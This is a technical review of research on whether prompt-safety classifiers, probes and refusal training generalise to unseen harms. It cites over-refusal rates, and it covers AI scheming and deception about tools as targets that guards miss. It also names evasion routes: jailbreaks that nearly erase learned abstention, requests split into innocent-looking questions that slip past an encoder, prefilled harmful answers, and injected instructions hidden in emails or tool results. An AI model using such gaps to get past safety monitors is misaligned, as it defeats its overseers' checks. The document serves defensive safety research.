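Holding out a topic tests more directly whether a classifier recognises new harms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this with WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, by removing a risk topic from the training data and checking whether the classifier flagged prompts on that topic as unsafe. In three of four cases, it did about as well as a classifier trained on all the data. The exception was copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%.

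The researchers conclude that their classifier learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. That seems plausible, and their result is the best evidence here that training on some subjects carries over to others. Copyright fits this explanation, because a request for the text of a novel has no victim and no violent or hateful language, and differs from a legitimate request mainly in who owns the text. However, the unseen topics came from the same dataset as the rest, so the unsafe prompts may share a style as well as a moral quality. The test also used only unsafe prompts, so it can't show how many harmless prompts on the same topic the classifier would block.

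Another approach is to make the detector ignore the topic. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a request's goal from its framing. The goal might be to cheat in an exam, and the framing a scene for a film script. Their method, FrameShield, looks for suspicious framing, so in principle it doesn't matter whether the goal is new.

To separate goal from framing, Farzam and colleagues had a language model write thousands of prompts, some sharing a goal but not a framing, and others sharing a framing but not a goal. They then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. Training makes goal vectors more similar when prompts share a goal, does the same for framing vectors when prompts share a framing, and penalises overlap between the goal and framing vectors. A further term makes the network keep enough information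 in the two vectors to reconstruct the original activations.

FrameShield then compares a new prompt's framing with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It rescales the framing vector so that every direction has equal variance among the harmless prompts, giving a vector z. It ignores the main directions in which harmless framings vary, and measures what is left:

$$s(x)=\lVert z-PP^\top z\rVert^2$$

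Here $PP^\top z$ is the part of $z$ that lies in the ignored directions. The threshold is set to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, five times the rate allowed in MOOD. FrameShield is only loosely related to outlier exposure because its final stage learns only from harmless prompts, although the network that produces the vectors was also trained on harmful ones.

Farzam and colleagues tested the detector on categories of goal, such as fraud or misinformation, that they had left out when calibrating it. The version that reads the language model's last layer had an average accuracy of 73% on familiar goals and 72% on unseen ones, across eight language models. A second version uses 125 harmful prompts to choose the most informative layer. Its accuracy was 81% on familiar goals but 74% on unseen ones, and with one model it fell from 94% to 65%. This is probably because the best layer for known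 goals isn't always the best for others, so the extra information about known harms made the detector more specialised.

FrameShield's gap on unseen goals is small partly because of its design and partly because the test was easier. Since the method ignores the goal, its training data doesn't have to cover the range of possible goals. But the unseen goals came in familiar framings, written by the same language model in the same style. The paper also doesn't say whether the network that separates goals from framings was trained without the unseen goals. The method still needs harmless examples that cover harmless framings, or a novelist's honest request could look suspicious. It could also miss a plainly worded harmful request, which has little framing to detect. Its accuracy of 72% is modest, even if it holds up on unseen goals.

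### Unseen benchmarks

Developers most often support claims of generalisation by testing on a benchmark that they didn't train on. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, did this with encoders, small models that read a whole text at once and classify it without writing anything. They trained two encoders on about 563,000 pairs of prompts and replies, labelled by a majority vote of seven automatic judges. They tested the encoders on 42,899 replies to prompts from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate.

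The encoder with 150 million parameters caught 57.8% of the harmful replies, and 51.9% of its alarms were correct. The encoder with 400 million parameters caught 85.4%, but only 30.4% of its alarms were correct. The larger model caught more mainly because its threshold was looser, not because it generalised much better. Its AUROC was slightly lower (0.929 against 0.939), and the published figures imply that it flagged about 10% of the safe replies, compared with 2% for the smaller model.

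Both encoders did better overall than Llama Guard 4, a released guard with 12 billion parameters, which caught 34.2% of harmful cases and was right in 44.0% of the cases it flagged. The encoders probably did better because their training data was broad, combining 14 datasets and replies from 16 language models. That breadth also makes the test less novel, because most of the harms were familiar to the encoders even though the benchmarks were new. Training included the same four attack techniques as the test, and two of the four language models whose replies appear in the test. Some of JailbreakBench's harmful requests also come from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were both in the training data.

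The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of harmful replies when the attacker split a request into innocent-looking questions and asked for a summary at the end, compared with 30.5% for a single direct prompt. The encoder's input contains only the last exchange, not the earlier questions. The larger encoder missed 11.6% of harmful replies to split requests, again helped by its looser threshold.

Jeon and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to noisy labels. On a subset where the judges largely agreed, the smaller encoder's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.55 to 0.80. Most of that gain was in precision, and the encoder still missed 31% of the harmful replies. Keeping only cases where judges agree also removes the hard ones and favours an encoder trained on such judges' votes.

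Jeon and colleagues state that the labels apply to the prompts, not the replies. Most prompts in the benchmarks are hazardous, yet the results imply that only about 5% of the examples are labelled harmful. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the exact error rates deserve less weight than the comparison between models.

A detector trained on a single dataset usually loses much more accuracy when it is applied to another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested two detectors on 12 transfers between datasets. The new detector, which compares a prompt with learned prototypes, was more accurate than an ordinary classifier in eight of them. In the error rates the paper highlights, the ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 47.3% of harmless prompts and missed 16.7% of harmful ones, while the new detector wrongly flagged 32.6% and missed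 26.1%. The new detector largely traded one kind of error for the other, and neither would be usable as a filter at those rates.

### Recognising that a harm is new

A guard can also flag a new harm as unsafe without identifying it as new. This matters to developers who want to send unfamiliar cases to a human reviewer or collect them for the next round of training. *ProGuard* (2025) tests whether guards that handle both text and images can identify new harms. The researchers removed half the categories from a guard's list of harms, gave it unsafe content, and asked it whether the content belonged to any remaining category.

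This was difficult for most guards. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task with reinforcement learning did considerably better, and could often suggest a sensible name for the missing category. The test supplies the list of known harms along with the content, so a guard can compare the two. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" has no such list and cannot report that a harm is new, even when it correctly blocks the content.

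## Do models trained to refuse known harms refuse unseen ones?

Chatbots that learn to refuse one collection of harmful requests usually refuse most of the requests in other collections too. It is much less clear whether they would refuse a kind of harm that was absent from their training. The main experiments on refusal don't test this by excluding a kind of harm from training, and experiments with harmless topics suggest that abstention generalises unevenly and that models often decline questions they should answer.

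### A token for refusing

The refusal token that Jain and colleagues put at the start of every refusal in their training data is the closest a chatbot comes to having an abstention class. If r is the refusal token, x the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the words of the refusal, the loss on one refusal is

$$-\log p(r\mid x)\;-\;\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,r,y_{<t})$$

The first term is the abstention-class loss, with the model's whole vocabulary in place of the K ordinary labels. The second term trains the model to write a refusal once the token appears.

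The model refuses when $p(r\mid x)$ exceeds a threshold T, so lowering T makes it refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, without retraining. If there is no threshold to adjust, a developer who wants a different refusal rate usually has to change the share of refusals in the training data and train again.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ordinary conversations and on CoCoNot, a dataset with about 10,000 refusals. The refusals cover unsafe requests, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, tasks the model cannot do, and requests that treat it as a person. CoCoNot also has about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble the refused requests but should be answered. Even without a threshold, adding the token cut the share of contrast prompts the model wrongly refused from 18.2% to 13.3%, while the model still refused over 99% of unsafe requests.

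Giving each category its own token allows finer control. The system emits the most probable refusal token if the developer has selected its category and its probability exceeds T. With T set to 0.1 for two categories, refusals rose from 85% to 90% for requests that treat the model as a person and from 86% to 94% for questions with no definite answer. Wrong refusals of contrast prompts rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single shared token at the same threshold, they rose from 13.3% to 22.8%.

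A new kind of harm has no token of its own, so the model can only mark it with the token for a category it was trained on. That may sometimes be enough for the model to refuse. In CoCoNot, requests for stock tips belong to the category for treating the model as a person. The model often marked them with another category's token but still declined them.

Jain and colleagues tested their models on XSTest, which comes from a different source than their training data, but they did not hold out a category of harm. The model with a refusal token refused 90.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 16.4% of its safe ones. A model trained on the same data without the token refused 89.0% and 17.2%, so the token made little difference to transfer. When the researchers prevented the first model from using the token, it still refused 63.5% of the unsafe prompts. Some of this refusal probably came from something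 other than the refusal training, since the same Llama model refused 55% of CoCoNot's unsafe requests after training on ordinary conversations alone.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing unseen categories, they trained a model on about 2,000 refusals of one kind, for questions that depend on the current date or on events after the model's training. The refusal rate in CoCoNot's other categories rose from about 40% to 50%, but the rate on ordinary trivia questions also rose, from almost zero to about 15%. The model had become more likely to refuse in general, and the increase was at least as large on questions it should have answered as on those it should have refused.

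The researchers then added an equal number of contrast examples, which asked about dated events the model could know about. Refusals of trivia no longer rose, but neither did refusals in the other categories. The contrast examples taught the model which questions of one kind to refuse, and removed the apparent transfer to other kinds.

### Teaching a model to avoid rivers

In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) taught models to abstain on harmless topics so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. Their benchmark, SELECT, uses 394 concepts from a knowledge graph, a database that records how things are related. A model told to abstain on rivers should also abstain on the Nile, a descendant of "rivers" in the graph. It should still answer questions about oceans, a sibling, and bodies of water in general, an ancestor.

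Vasisht and colleagues compared five techniques. Two use only a prompt. One prompt tells the model to refuse a given topic, and the other adds six worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Activation steering checks whether the model's activations resemble those for the topic and, if so, adds a vector that makes the model refuse. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on refusals for the topic and ordinary answers for others. The last technique adds a round of preference training, which teaches the model to favour one response over another.

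The table gives average percentages for the four open models on which the researchers ran all five techniques.

| Technique | Questions on the topic refused | Questions on descendants refused | Questions on siblings and ancestors answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5 | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| Instruction with examples | 92.2 | 71.9 | 67.0 |
| Activation steering | 87.2 | 60.7 | 86.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 79.4 | 69.2 |
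| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63.1 | 46.1 | 85.1 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate fell by only 7 points between the topic and its descendants, compared with 17 to 26 points for the other methods. A likely reason is that the fine-tuning data already covered descendants. For each topic, it contained refusals of 20 questions about the topic and 20 about its descendants. The prompt with examples had only two questions about descendants, and the bare instruction had none. The difference in data can't be the whole explanation, because the models that went on to preference training had seen the same questions and their refusal rate still fell by 17 points.

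Fine-tuning also made models more likely to refuse in general. They refused 31% of the questions about siblings and ancestors, compared with 14% under activation steering. Refusal rates were higher for descendants than for siblings and ancestors by 49 percentage points with fine-tuning and 47 with steering. The two techniques therefore separated descendants from siblings and ancestors about equally well, and fine-tuned models refused more questions about descendants largely because they refused more questions of every kind.

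Gaps in the models' knowledge of how concepts are related explain only part of the failure to generalise. When Vasisht and colleagues asked the models whether one concept was a kind of another, the models answered incorrectly in only about 35% of the cases where abstention had failed to carry over. In the other cases, a model trained to abstain on rivers might correctly identify the Nile as a river but still answer questions about it.

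Rewording a question could defeat abstention almost entirely. In a small test on 30 topics, the researchers used ten known jailbreaks and reported the worst result for each abstention technique. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 0.3%, while the model prompted with examples still refused 67% of questions on the topic.

In safety terms, the descendant test is like training a model to refuse fraud requests and testing it on phishing. Weapons would be a sibling of fraud, and SELECT counts refusing a sibling as an error, although a developer of safety training would want the model to refuse weapons requests too. If the model has learned to abstain on the broader concept of harm, weapons are a descendant instead. How a model responds to an unseen harm therefore depends on which concept it infers from its examples. SELECT mostly makes the intended concept clear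 by including ordinary answers about everything outside the chosen topic.

### Harmful requests from outside benchmarks

More recent work by Kumar and colleagues tests refusal on harmful requests, using the models from which other developers had removed refusals. Their training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x with a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$, the loss is

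$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model can move from the reference. At the start the two models are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the safe response by 5 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 15, the bracket is 20 and the loss falls to −log σ(2) ≈ 0.13.

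Kumar and colleagues first had to clean their training data, which came from two datasets of paired responses. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response is the safer of the pair but not necessarily safe, and 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe. In HH-RLHF, annotators had often preferred the more helpful response, and 87% of the rejected responses were safe. The researchers kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

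Standard DPO presents the pairs in random order, but their method goes from easy to hard:

1. The untrained model answers each prompt, and a sentence encoder measures how similar its answer is to the safe and unsafe responses. A pair is easy if the answer is much closer to the safe response.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by difficulty and divide them into three equal groups, one for each stage of training.
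3. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. The available share grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage.
4. At the end of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that received a harmful response, averaged over AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, three benchmarks that were not used in training.

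| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Easy-to-hard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.7 | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 73.9 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Average | 84.9 | 23.5 | 9.9 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary preference training, and the easy-to-hard order then more than halved the remaining harmful responses. A test on held-out pairs from the training distribution would have missed most of this second gain, because the two methods differed there by less than three points in how often the model gave the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one.

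Over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest was at most 1.6% with standard training and 1.1% with the easy-to-hard method, so the gains did not come from refusing anything that sounded alarming. This is better evidence of selective transfer than the refusal-token experiments provide, although XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam benchmark, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO.

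Much of the benefit seems to come from introducing harder pairs gradually. Doing this in a single stage, with a fixed reference model, reduced the average rate of harmful responses to about 14%. Training in three stages with updated reference models, but with the pairs in random order within each stage, reduced it only to about 19%.

The full method also affected more of each response. Standard safety training often works mainly on the first few words, so a model may continue a harmful answer once someone else has started it. Kumar and colleagues found that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe responses, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of each token by an average of 3.3, while the full method lowered it by 9.0. In an attack that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, Qwen's rate of harmful responses fell from 60.0% to 23.5%.

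The true rates of harmful responses may be higher than those in the table. Human annotators checked 100 responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful and 100 it had labelled safe, and they considered 13 of the "safe" ones harmful. If the same error rate applied to each trained model, the averages would be about 33% for standard DPO and 22% for the easy-to-hard method, a slightly smaller gap than the published one. This correction is rough because the sample also included responses from untrained models.

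The results also depend on the training data. In single runs on a different set of pairs, about four times larger but noisier, Llama trained with standard DPO gave harmful responses to 72.2% of prompts, and Qwen to 58.5%. The easy-to-hard method reduced Qwen's rate to 23.2%, but Llama's only to 65.6%.

Every type of harm in the benchmarks also appears in the training data, so these experiments show transfer to new requests more than to new kinds of harm.

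### Do models represent harm in general?

If a model represents harm in general, training it to refuse fraud could link refusal to that representation and lead it to refuse requests about weapons too. Three papers from 2026 look for common signals inside models. All three intervene on models that have already had broad safety training, so they can show that transfer is plausible but not that narrow refusal training produces it.

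In the first, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed individual weights from models. They collected harmful responses from jailbroken models and estimated how much the loss L on those responses would rise if they set a weight W to zero:

$$\Delta L\approx -\,W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

A large increase means the weight helps the model write the harmful response. The researchers deleted the weights with the largest increases, except those also important for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

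To test whether different harms share these weights, they chose weights using one category of harm and measured harmful output in another. They excluded prompts that belonged to both categories. When testing malware against privacy violations, for example, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights chosen using malware responses substantially reduced harmful output on hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and other pairs of categories gave similar results. The weights overlapped considerably between categories of harm, but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions.

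This is good evidence that harmful answers on different subjects depend on some of the same weights. But those weights support writing harmful answers, not refusing to write them. Deleting them left the models able to refuse, recognise and explain harm, and deleting the weights for refusal left the models able to write harmful answers. So the result doesn't show that teaching a model to refuse requests for malware would teach it to refuse requests for hate speech.

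The common mechanism may be partly a product of broad training. Orgad and colleagues examined OLMo 3 checkpoints from each stage of training. Once refusals had been removed, they could impair the model's harmful writing separately from its general ability only in checkpoints from the preference-training stage onwards. A model trained to refuse only one or two harms might not develop the same separation.

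Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked at what distinguishes the categories. They compared the average activations for harmful prompts with those for closely matched harmless ones, which gave a vector $v_c$ for each of 11 categories and a vector $v_g$ for harm in general. They then removed from each category vector the part that points in the general direction:

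$$\tilde v_c=v_c-(v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Here $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. If $v_c$ were (3, 4) and $\hat v_g$ were (1, 0), the remainder would be (0, 4).

They added these remainders to the activations for harmless instructions and asked each model whether the instructions could cause harm. The remainders for hate speech and adult content made all three models much more likely to answer yes, while those for several other categories had little effect. Part of a model's representation of a harm therefore lies outside the general signal, and training on that harm could make refusal depend on this specific part, which other harms may lack.

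Judging a request harmful also didn't guarantee that a model would refuse it. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate speech raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions. The remainder for illegal activity raised them by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions. A model could recognise a new harm and still answer if its training had never linked that kind of recognition to refusal.

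*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, November 2026) compares refusal of harmful requests with other kinds of abstention. The researchers built pairs of questions that differ only in whether there is a reason to abstain. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without specifying the 2006 version. Another asks for the author of a real or an invented novel, and a third asks for instructions on a harmful or a harmless task. For each reason to abstain, the average difference in activations between paired questions gives a direction that the researchers can add to or subtract from the model's activations.

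At the layers where the directions worked best in Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between the directions for harm and missing knowledge, 0.16 between those for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between those for ambiguity and harm. Identical directions would score 1, and random directions in a space of this size would typically score about 0.02 above or below zero, so the overlap is small but probably real.

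Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain when it lacked knowledge but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting the harm direction affected abstention due to both ambiguity and lack of knowledge. In one example, the model did not recognise a fictional character before the intervention, but afterwards it invented an actress who had played her.

Training a chatbot to admit ignorance or ask for clarification is unlikely to be enough to make it refuse harmful requests. This fits the weak and unselective generalisation that Jain and colleagues found after training on questions about time. Itai and colleagues tested their directions only on questions built the same way as those used to find them, and note that generalisation to other data remains untested.

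Directions computed from separate datasets of harmful and harmless prompts had weaker effects than those computed from matched pairs, presumably because they also captured other differences between the datasets. Refusal training on similarly mismatched data could teach a model to rely on such differences instead of harmfulness.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The method rewards a model according to what it writes, and the model does not have to choose between answering fully and refusing.

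OpenAI's earlier model o3, which was trained to refuse, was given two requests for the same details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It answered fully when the request read like a technical exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. The possible harm was the same, but the model's decision depended on the user's apparent intent.

In the new method, the model first learns from examples to choose between answering fully, giving only general and safe information, and declining with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

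$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A flat refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 earns 0.2, while a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. A more detailed answer with h = 0.9 but a borderline safety score of 0.5 earns 0.45, so the model does better to leave out the risky details. Helpfulness includes useful warnings and alternatives, which means that a good refusal can also earn a high reward.

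In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with this method and one with refusal training. The new model's responses were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when requests were clearly harmless or clearly malicious, though they were slightly less safe for malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

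The remaining unsafe responses also tended to be less serious. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. These models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole difference, but the controlled models showed a similar shift.

Judging the answer rather than the request helps when a request for a known harm is disguised in a new way. A new cover story may hide the user's purpose, but dangerous instructions look much the same whatever question produced them, so the training examples don't need to cover as many ways of asking. They still need to cover the kinds of dangerous answer, because the safety score comes from a grader that applies a written policy for each category of harm. If no policy describes a new kind of harm, the grader may rate a harmful answer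 as completely safe, and training will then reward the model for being as helpful as possible.

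## Which assumption about outlier coverage fails first?

Developers who train a classifier on known harms assume that it learns to recognise harm itself rather than some other feature of its training sets. This is probably the first of the five assumptions to fail, because it can fail even on a new collection of familiar kinds of request. Failures are worst when the harm takes an unfamiliar form and is visible only in the model's actions.

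An assumption fails "first" if the smallest change in the inputs breaks it, and "worst" if its failure is followed by the largest loss of detection. No single study ranks the assumptions, so the order here is inferred from several experiments. These used different models, thresholds and measures, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

### The same kind of harm from a new source

When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of the requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Each dataset was in the training data when the other was tested, so training on HarmBench seems to help a probe catch AdvBench requests much more than the reverse. The reason may be that HarmBench is broader, since it contains "contextual" requests as well as direct ones.

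The probe's good result on AdvBench also seems to have depended on having HarmBench in its training data. When both datasets were excluded from training, the probe caught only 44.6% of their combined requests. If its recall on HarmBench stayed at 42.8%, its recall on AdvBench must have fallen to about 46%.

The probe's performance also varied within other categories. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results of software tools, but 71.4% of those in LLMail, which hides them in emails. It correctly classified 78.6% of the prompts in one jailbreak dataset and 55.8% in another. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in the Dolly dataset and 17.4% of the Enron emails, both new sources of harmless text.

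A developer could hardly have predicted which sources a probe would miss, because they differ from model to model. A probe on Llama caught nearly all of InjecAgent, while one on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### What the probes had learned

To see which features the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role play. Fomin trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight $w_j$ with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ in a probe trained without dataset i. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio across all the datasets:

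$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.8 without the Enron emails and 0.1 without a set of attempts to extract passwords. If leaving out any other dataset lowers the weight no further, the feature's retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, so its weight depends almost entirely on the password dataset. A negative retention means that leaving out some dataset changes the feature from a sign of attack to a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

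Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend on the cut-off, with Llama's rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Low retention is also imperfect evidence of a shortcut, because a probe can shift weight between two features that carry similar information even if neither is specific to a dataset.

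Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, so they gave the probe little information about attacks in general. The other six are harder to spot because they were active much more often on malicious prompts, as a real attack feature would be. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing.

The datasets are easy to tell apart, so a probe could easily use features that distinguish them. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

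Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap between familiar and held-out datasets. The remedies included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the categories of attack, deleting the shortcut features, and training against a second classifier trained to identify the dataset. Changes in average accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points. Fomin didn't search every setting, so better-tuned versions might work better.

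In the least successful remedy, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, and average accuracy fell. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that reveal an attack. This is plausible because an email format may both identify a dataset and help show where an attacker has hidden an instruction.

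This evidence makes shortcuts a likely cause of the failures on new sources, but Fomin explicitly does not claim this. Deleting the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. The experiment does not show how much of the probe's remaining performance comes from recognising datasets.

### Probes trained on one source of harm

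The losses were much larger in *False Sense of Security*, which trained each probe on only one harmful dataset (BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions) and one harmless one (Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions). On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. The paper reports drops of 15 to 99 points on other datasets, but its detailed results show drops of 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts from Dolly and 56 to 99 points on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench.

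One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison with Fomin's probes. The probe trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, while the one trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 15.2% and 7.5%. Fomin's probe was trained on many more datasets, but when AdvBench and HarmBench were both excluded from training, it caught only 44.6% of the two combined. Adding many datasets of other kinds of attack may therefore help less than adding one closely related dataset. The two experiments used different classifiers and samples, so this is only suggestive.

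The researchers used several tests to trace the failures to surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data. This shows that a classifier could solve the training task without understanding harm, though not that the probes did so.

The earlier test, in which the probes flagged most harmless rewrites of harmful prompts, is more direct. The researchers then had a language model reword the harmless versions in a different style. For probes trained with Alpaca, accuracy on the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. Both versions were harmless, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the phrasing.

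However, the instructions for the first set of rewrites asked for substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some of the false alarms may be reactions to strange text. XSTest, a simpler test, avoids this problem. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of its safe prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Alarming words were evidently enough to trigger the probes in many cases.

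When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right about 96.5% to 99.8% of the time on AdvBench and HarmBench. The information needed to recognise harm was therefore available somewhere in each model, but the probes didn't learn to use it from the narrow training sets.

David and Fomin (2026) gave a partial reply in *Prompted to Discriminate*, where they tried to help probes find this information. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer the user sees. One version of the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and another named them "A" and "B".

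Across nine held-out datasets, the first version raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and the second by 3.6. The gains were slightly smaller on Gemma and about one point or less on Qwen. David and Fomin argue that trigger words can't explain the gain, since the letters A and B aren't trigger words. But this control removes trigger words only from the added instruction, and the probe may still rely on those in the user's prompt.

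They leave the objection about phrasing open, because their instruction is itself a fixed pattern, and they don't claim that the probe detects harm itself. The practical benefit is also less certain than it looks from the AUROC. With 1% false positives, the Llama probe's recall on HarmBench was 24.2% without an instruction, 4.5% with the letters and 44.8% with the named classes, so even the best version missed more than half of the requests.

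### Kinds of harm with few training examples

Thin coverage is a somewhat larger change because both the source and the mix of harms differ from training. Kumar and colleagues compared kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of their training prompts with more common kinds. After standard preference training, their chatbots responded harmfully to 29.7% of test prompts about the rare kinds and 16.5% of prompts about the others.

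This gap has only a small effect on the total. The rare kinds made up 38.6% of the test prompts and the others 61.3%, so the overall rate of harmful responses was

$$0.386\times 29.7+0.613\times 16.5\approx 21.6\%$$

If the test prompts had followed the training mix, it would have been

$$0.140\times 29.7+0.863\times 16.5\approx 18.4\%$$

(The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) The change in mix therefore accounts for about three points. Repeating the calculation with each kind of harm treated separately gives 19.2% for the training mix, which makes the difference even smaller.

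This calculation keeps the rate for each kind of harm fixed, so it doesn't show what more training data would achieve. If extra examples had brought the rare kinds down to 16.5%, the overall rate would have fallen by about five points. Most of the harmful responses would remain either way. We can't tell how many of them are due to the new sources, because Kumar and colleagues didn't measure the rate of harmful responses to prompts from the training sources.

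The rare kinds may also be harder to recognise. Two of the highest rates of harmful responses were for political campaigning (43.5%) and unqualified professional advice (42.3%), where a harmful request can look much like a legitimate one. The models gave no harmful responses about child sexual abuse, although it made up only 0.9% of the training prompts. The harm there is obvious, so a few examples may be enough to teach the models to refuse.

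The number of training examples is a poor predictor of the rate of harmful responses, even among the rare kinds of harm. Economic harm had more training prompts than adult content (3.4% against 2.1%) but a higher rate of harmful responses (32.6% against 19.3%). The highest rate, 51.8%, was for prompts labelled as "other" or not clearly harmful, which made up 10.6% of the training data. Leaving them out lowers the rate for the well-covered kinds from 16.5% to about 13.8%, so the gap between rare and common harms depends partly on whether these prompts are included.

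The training method matters too. Training on the same examples with the easy-to-hard method cut the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% for the rare kinds of harm and from 16.5% to 4.4% for the others. Thin coverage was still a disadvantage, as the rare kinds remained about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful response, compared with 1.8 times before.

### Unfamiliar forms and harm in the response

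The benchmark by Feng and colleagues separates two further changes, new assistant behaviour and unfamiliar prompt forms, using the same guard and threshold for both. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard caught 90.8% of familiar harm, an average of 56.6% across the three kinds of failure where only the assistant's behaviour is new, and an average of 12.4% across the four where the prompts also have an unfamiliar form. All six guards in the benchmark did worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

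The second average combines 46.3% for jailbreaks, where the request itself is harmful, with nearly 0% for insecure code and deception about tools, where the harm lies in what the assistant does. An unfamiliar form alone therefore lowered the rate by about 44 points, and an unfamiliar form combined with harm visible only in the assistant's actions lowered it by about 90.

New behaviour after a familiar prompt affected the guard less predictably. Its recall fell by only 8 points for controlling replies, the kind closest to its training data, but by 54 points for scheming. Where the harm appears seems to matter less than whether the guard was trained on anything similar.

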